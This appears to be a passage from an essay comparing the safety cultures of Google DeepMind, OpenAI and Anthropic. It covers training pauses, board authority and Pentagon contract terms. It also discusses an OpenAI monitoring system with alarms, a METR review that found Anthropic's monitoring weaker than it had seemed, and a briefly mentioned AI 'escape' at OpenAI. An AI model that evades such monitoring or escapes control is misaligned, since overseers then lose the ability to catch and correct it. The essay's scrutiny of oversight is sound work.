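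OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which models earn rewards for completing tasks) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a new monitoring system that adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. When the system raises its most serious alarm, staff are supposed to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas at Ben & Jerry's it fell on the board that objected.

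*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) calls the pause OpenAI's first for safety. It followed a public embarrassment that had taken an estimated $4 million to $15 million in computing power to investigate. This fits the pattern in nuclear plants and nursing homes, where owners took more care when harm was expensive. OpenAI is now rewriting the framework that required the slowdown, so outsiders will have to see whether the new version would require one too.

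On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The delay therefore contributes very little to public safety, but it is more impressive as a sign of who holds authority inside Anthropic, because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and had good reason to appear fast.

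Outside reviewers have also found weaknesses in Anthropic's safety work. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misaligned behaviour. They thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and examples withheld from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it had looked from outside.

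Anthropic could have vetoed that review but let it appear, which counts in its favour. But Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because Anthropic has that veto power. Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it, and some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. Although Anthropic has no parent company, its reviewers depend on it in the same way that Google's internal councils depend on Google. Labs owned by larger companies also take part in outside testing. Google joined Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

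### The Pentagon's terms

In the same week of February 2026 that Anthropic loosened its own policy, it refused to drop its bans on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use the models for any lawful purpose. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic stood to lose a contract worth up to $200 million. The label also threatened its sales to other military contractors, and the company sued.

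OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons and left OpenAI in control of its safety systems. If so, OpenAI got better terms than Google, which signed two months later and agreed to help adjust its filters at the government's request.

Anthropic survived the refusal. Karpf (2026), who is no admirer of the company, reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that by September it was ahead of OpenAI commercially and had recorded two profitable quarters. Nobody could have been sure of this outcome in February, so the refusal is better evidence of conviction than any published policy. It also shows that AI companies had more than one option despite competition and government pressure.

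### Three labs and six signs

The table compares the labs on the signs of a surviving safety culture.

| Sign | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stays | Hassabis ran the lab for 12 years after the sale | Both superalignment leaders and many colleagues left | Amodei, a co-founder, still runs it |
| Where safety staff report | About 90 people now report to global affairs; others stayed in the lab | To a head of safety | A named officer oversees the scaling policy |
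| Power to block | Google left a drone contest after an ethics review; no publicly known safety delay to a recent Gemini model | Slowed Astra and paused training | Delayed its next model |
| Publication | Safety reports, one about three weeks late | System cards and accounts of its pauses | Risk Reports every three to six months |
| Resources | Alignment team nearly doubled by August 2024 | Far less computing power than promised, then costly monitoring | No comparable figure |
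| Objectors | Could petition, but managers often did not reply | Could lose shares for refusing to sign, until 2024 | Anonymous reporting and a policy against retaliation |

Google DeepMind does not rank last among the three labs, because OpenAI treated departing critics worse and lost the leaders of its main safety team within a year of creating it. DeepMind's weakest result is on the power to block. However, Google was behind its rivals by August 2026 and had disclosed no escape like OpenAI's, so it had less reason to pause and more to lose by doing so.

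The two independent labs are also a poor control group. Musk helped found OpenAI because he did not want Google to control AGI, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, so neither company might exist if Google had not bought DeepMind. If the purchase helped start the race, it also caused some of the competitive pressure that seems to be a separate influence on safety culture. Staff also move between the labs. When Leike and Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic, they made OpenAI look worse and Anthropic look better without making the field as a whole more careful.

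Legal form differs too. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and its board had the kind of formal authority that DeepMind's founders wanted. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days because nearly all the staff had threatened to follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Such a move would have resembled a licence-and-hire deal, but without the licence. When OpenAI later restructured as a for-profit business, it removed the word "safely" from its mission statement (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which since April 2026 can request outside reviews of Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers. The trust has not yet publicly fought with management, so nobody knows whether it would fare better than OpenAI's board.

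Both labs have powerful outside investors. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have stakes in Anthropic. Both labs were preparing to list their shares in 2026, after which they would answer to the same kind of investors as Google does. All three companies also face new laws. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to show how its practices meet Californian and European rules, so some of the growth in safety paperwork at every lab is a response to legislation.

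The comparison includes only two independent labs, one of which refused the Pentagon's terms while the other signed. If the two are treated as a random sample, this result is consistent with a true refusal rate among independent labs anywhere from about 1% to 99%.

OpenAI and Anthropic both weakened their safety commitments without being bought, most likely because of competition, so independence alone doesn't ensure that a careful lab keeps its commitments. We can't tell from this comparison whether Google's ownership made DeepMind's changes larger or faster than they would otherwise have been. The clearest remaining difference is who had the authority to decide. Amodei could turn down the Pentagon and accept the consequences for his own company, whereas Hassabis would have had to persuade Pichai to accept them for all of Google.
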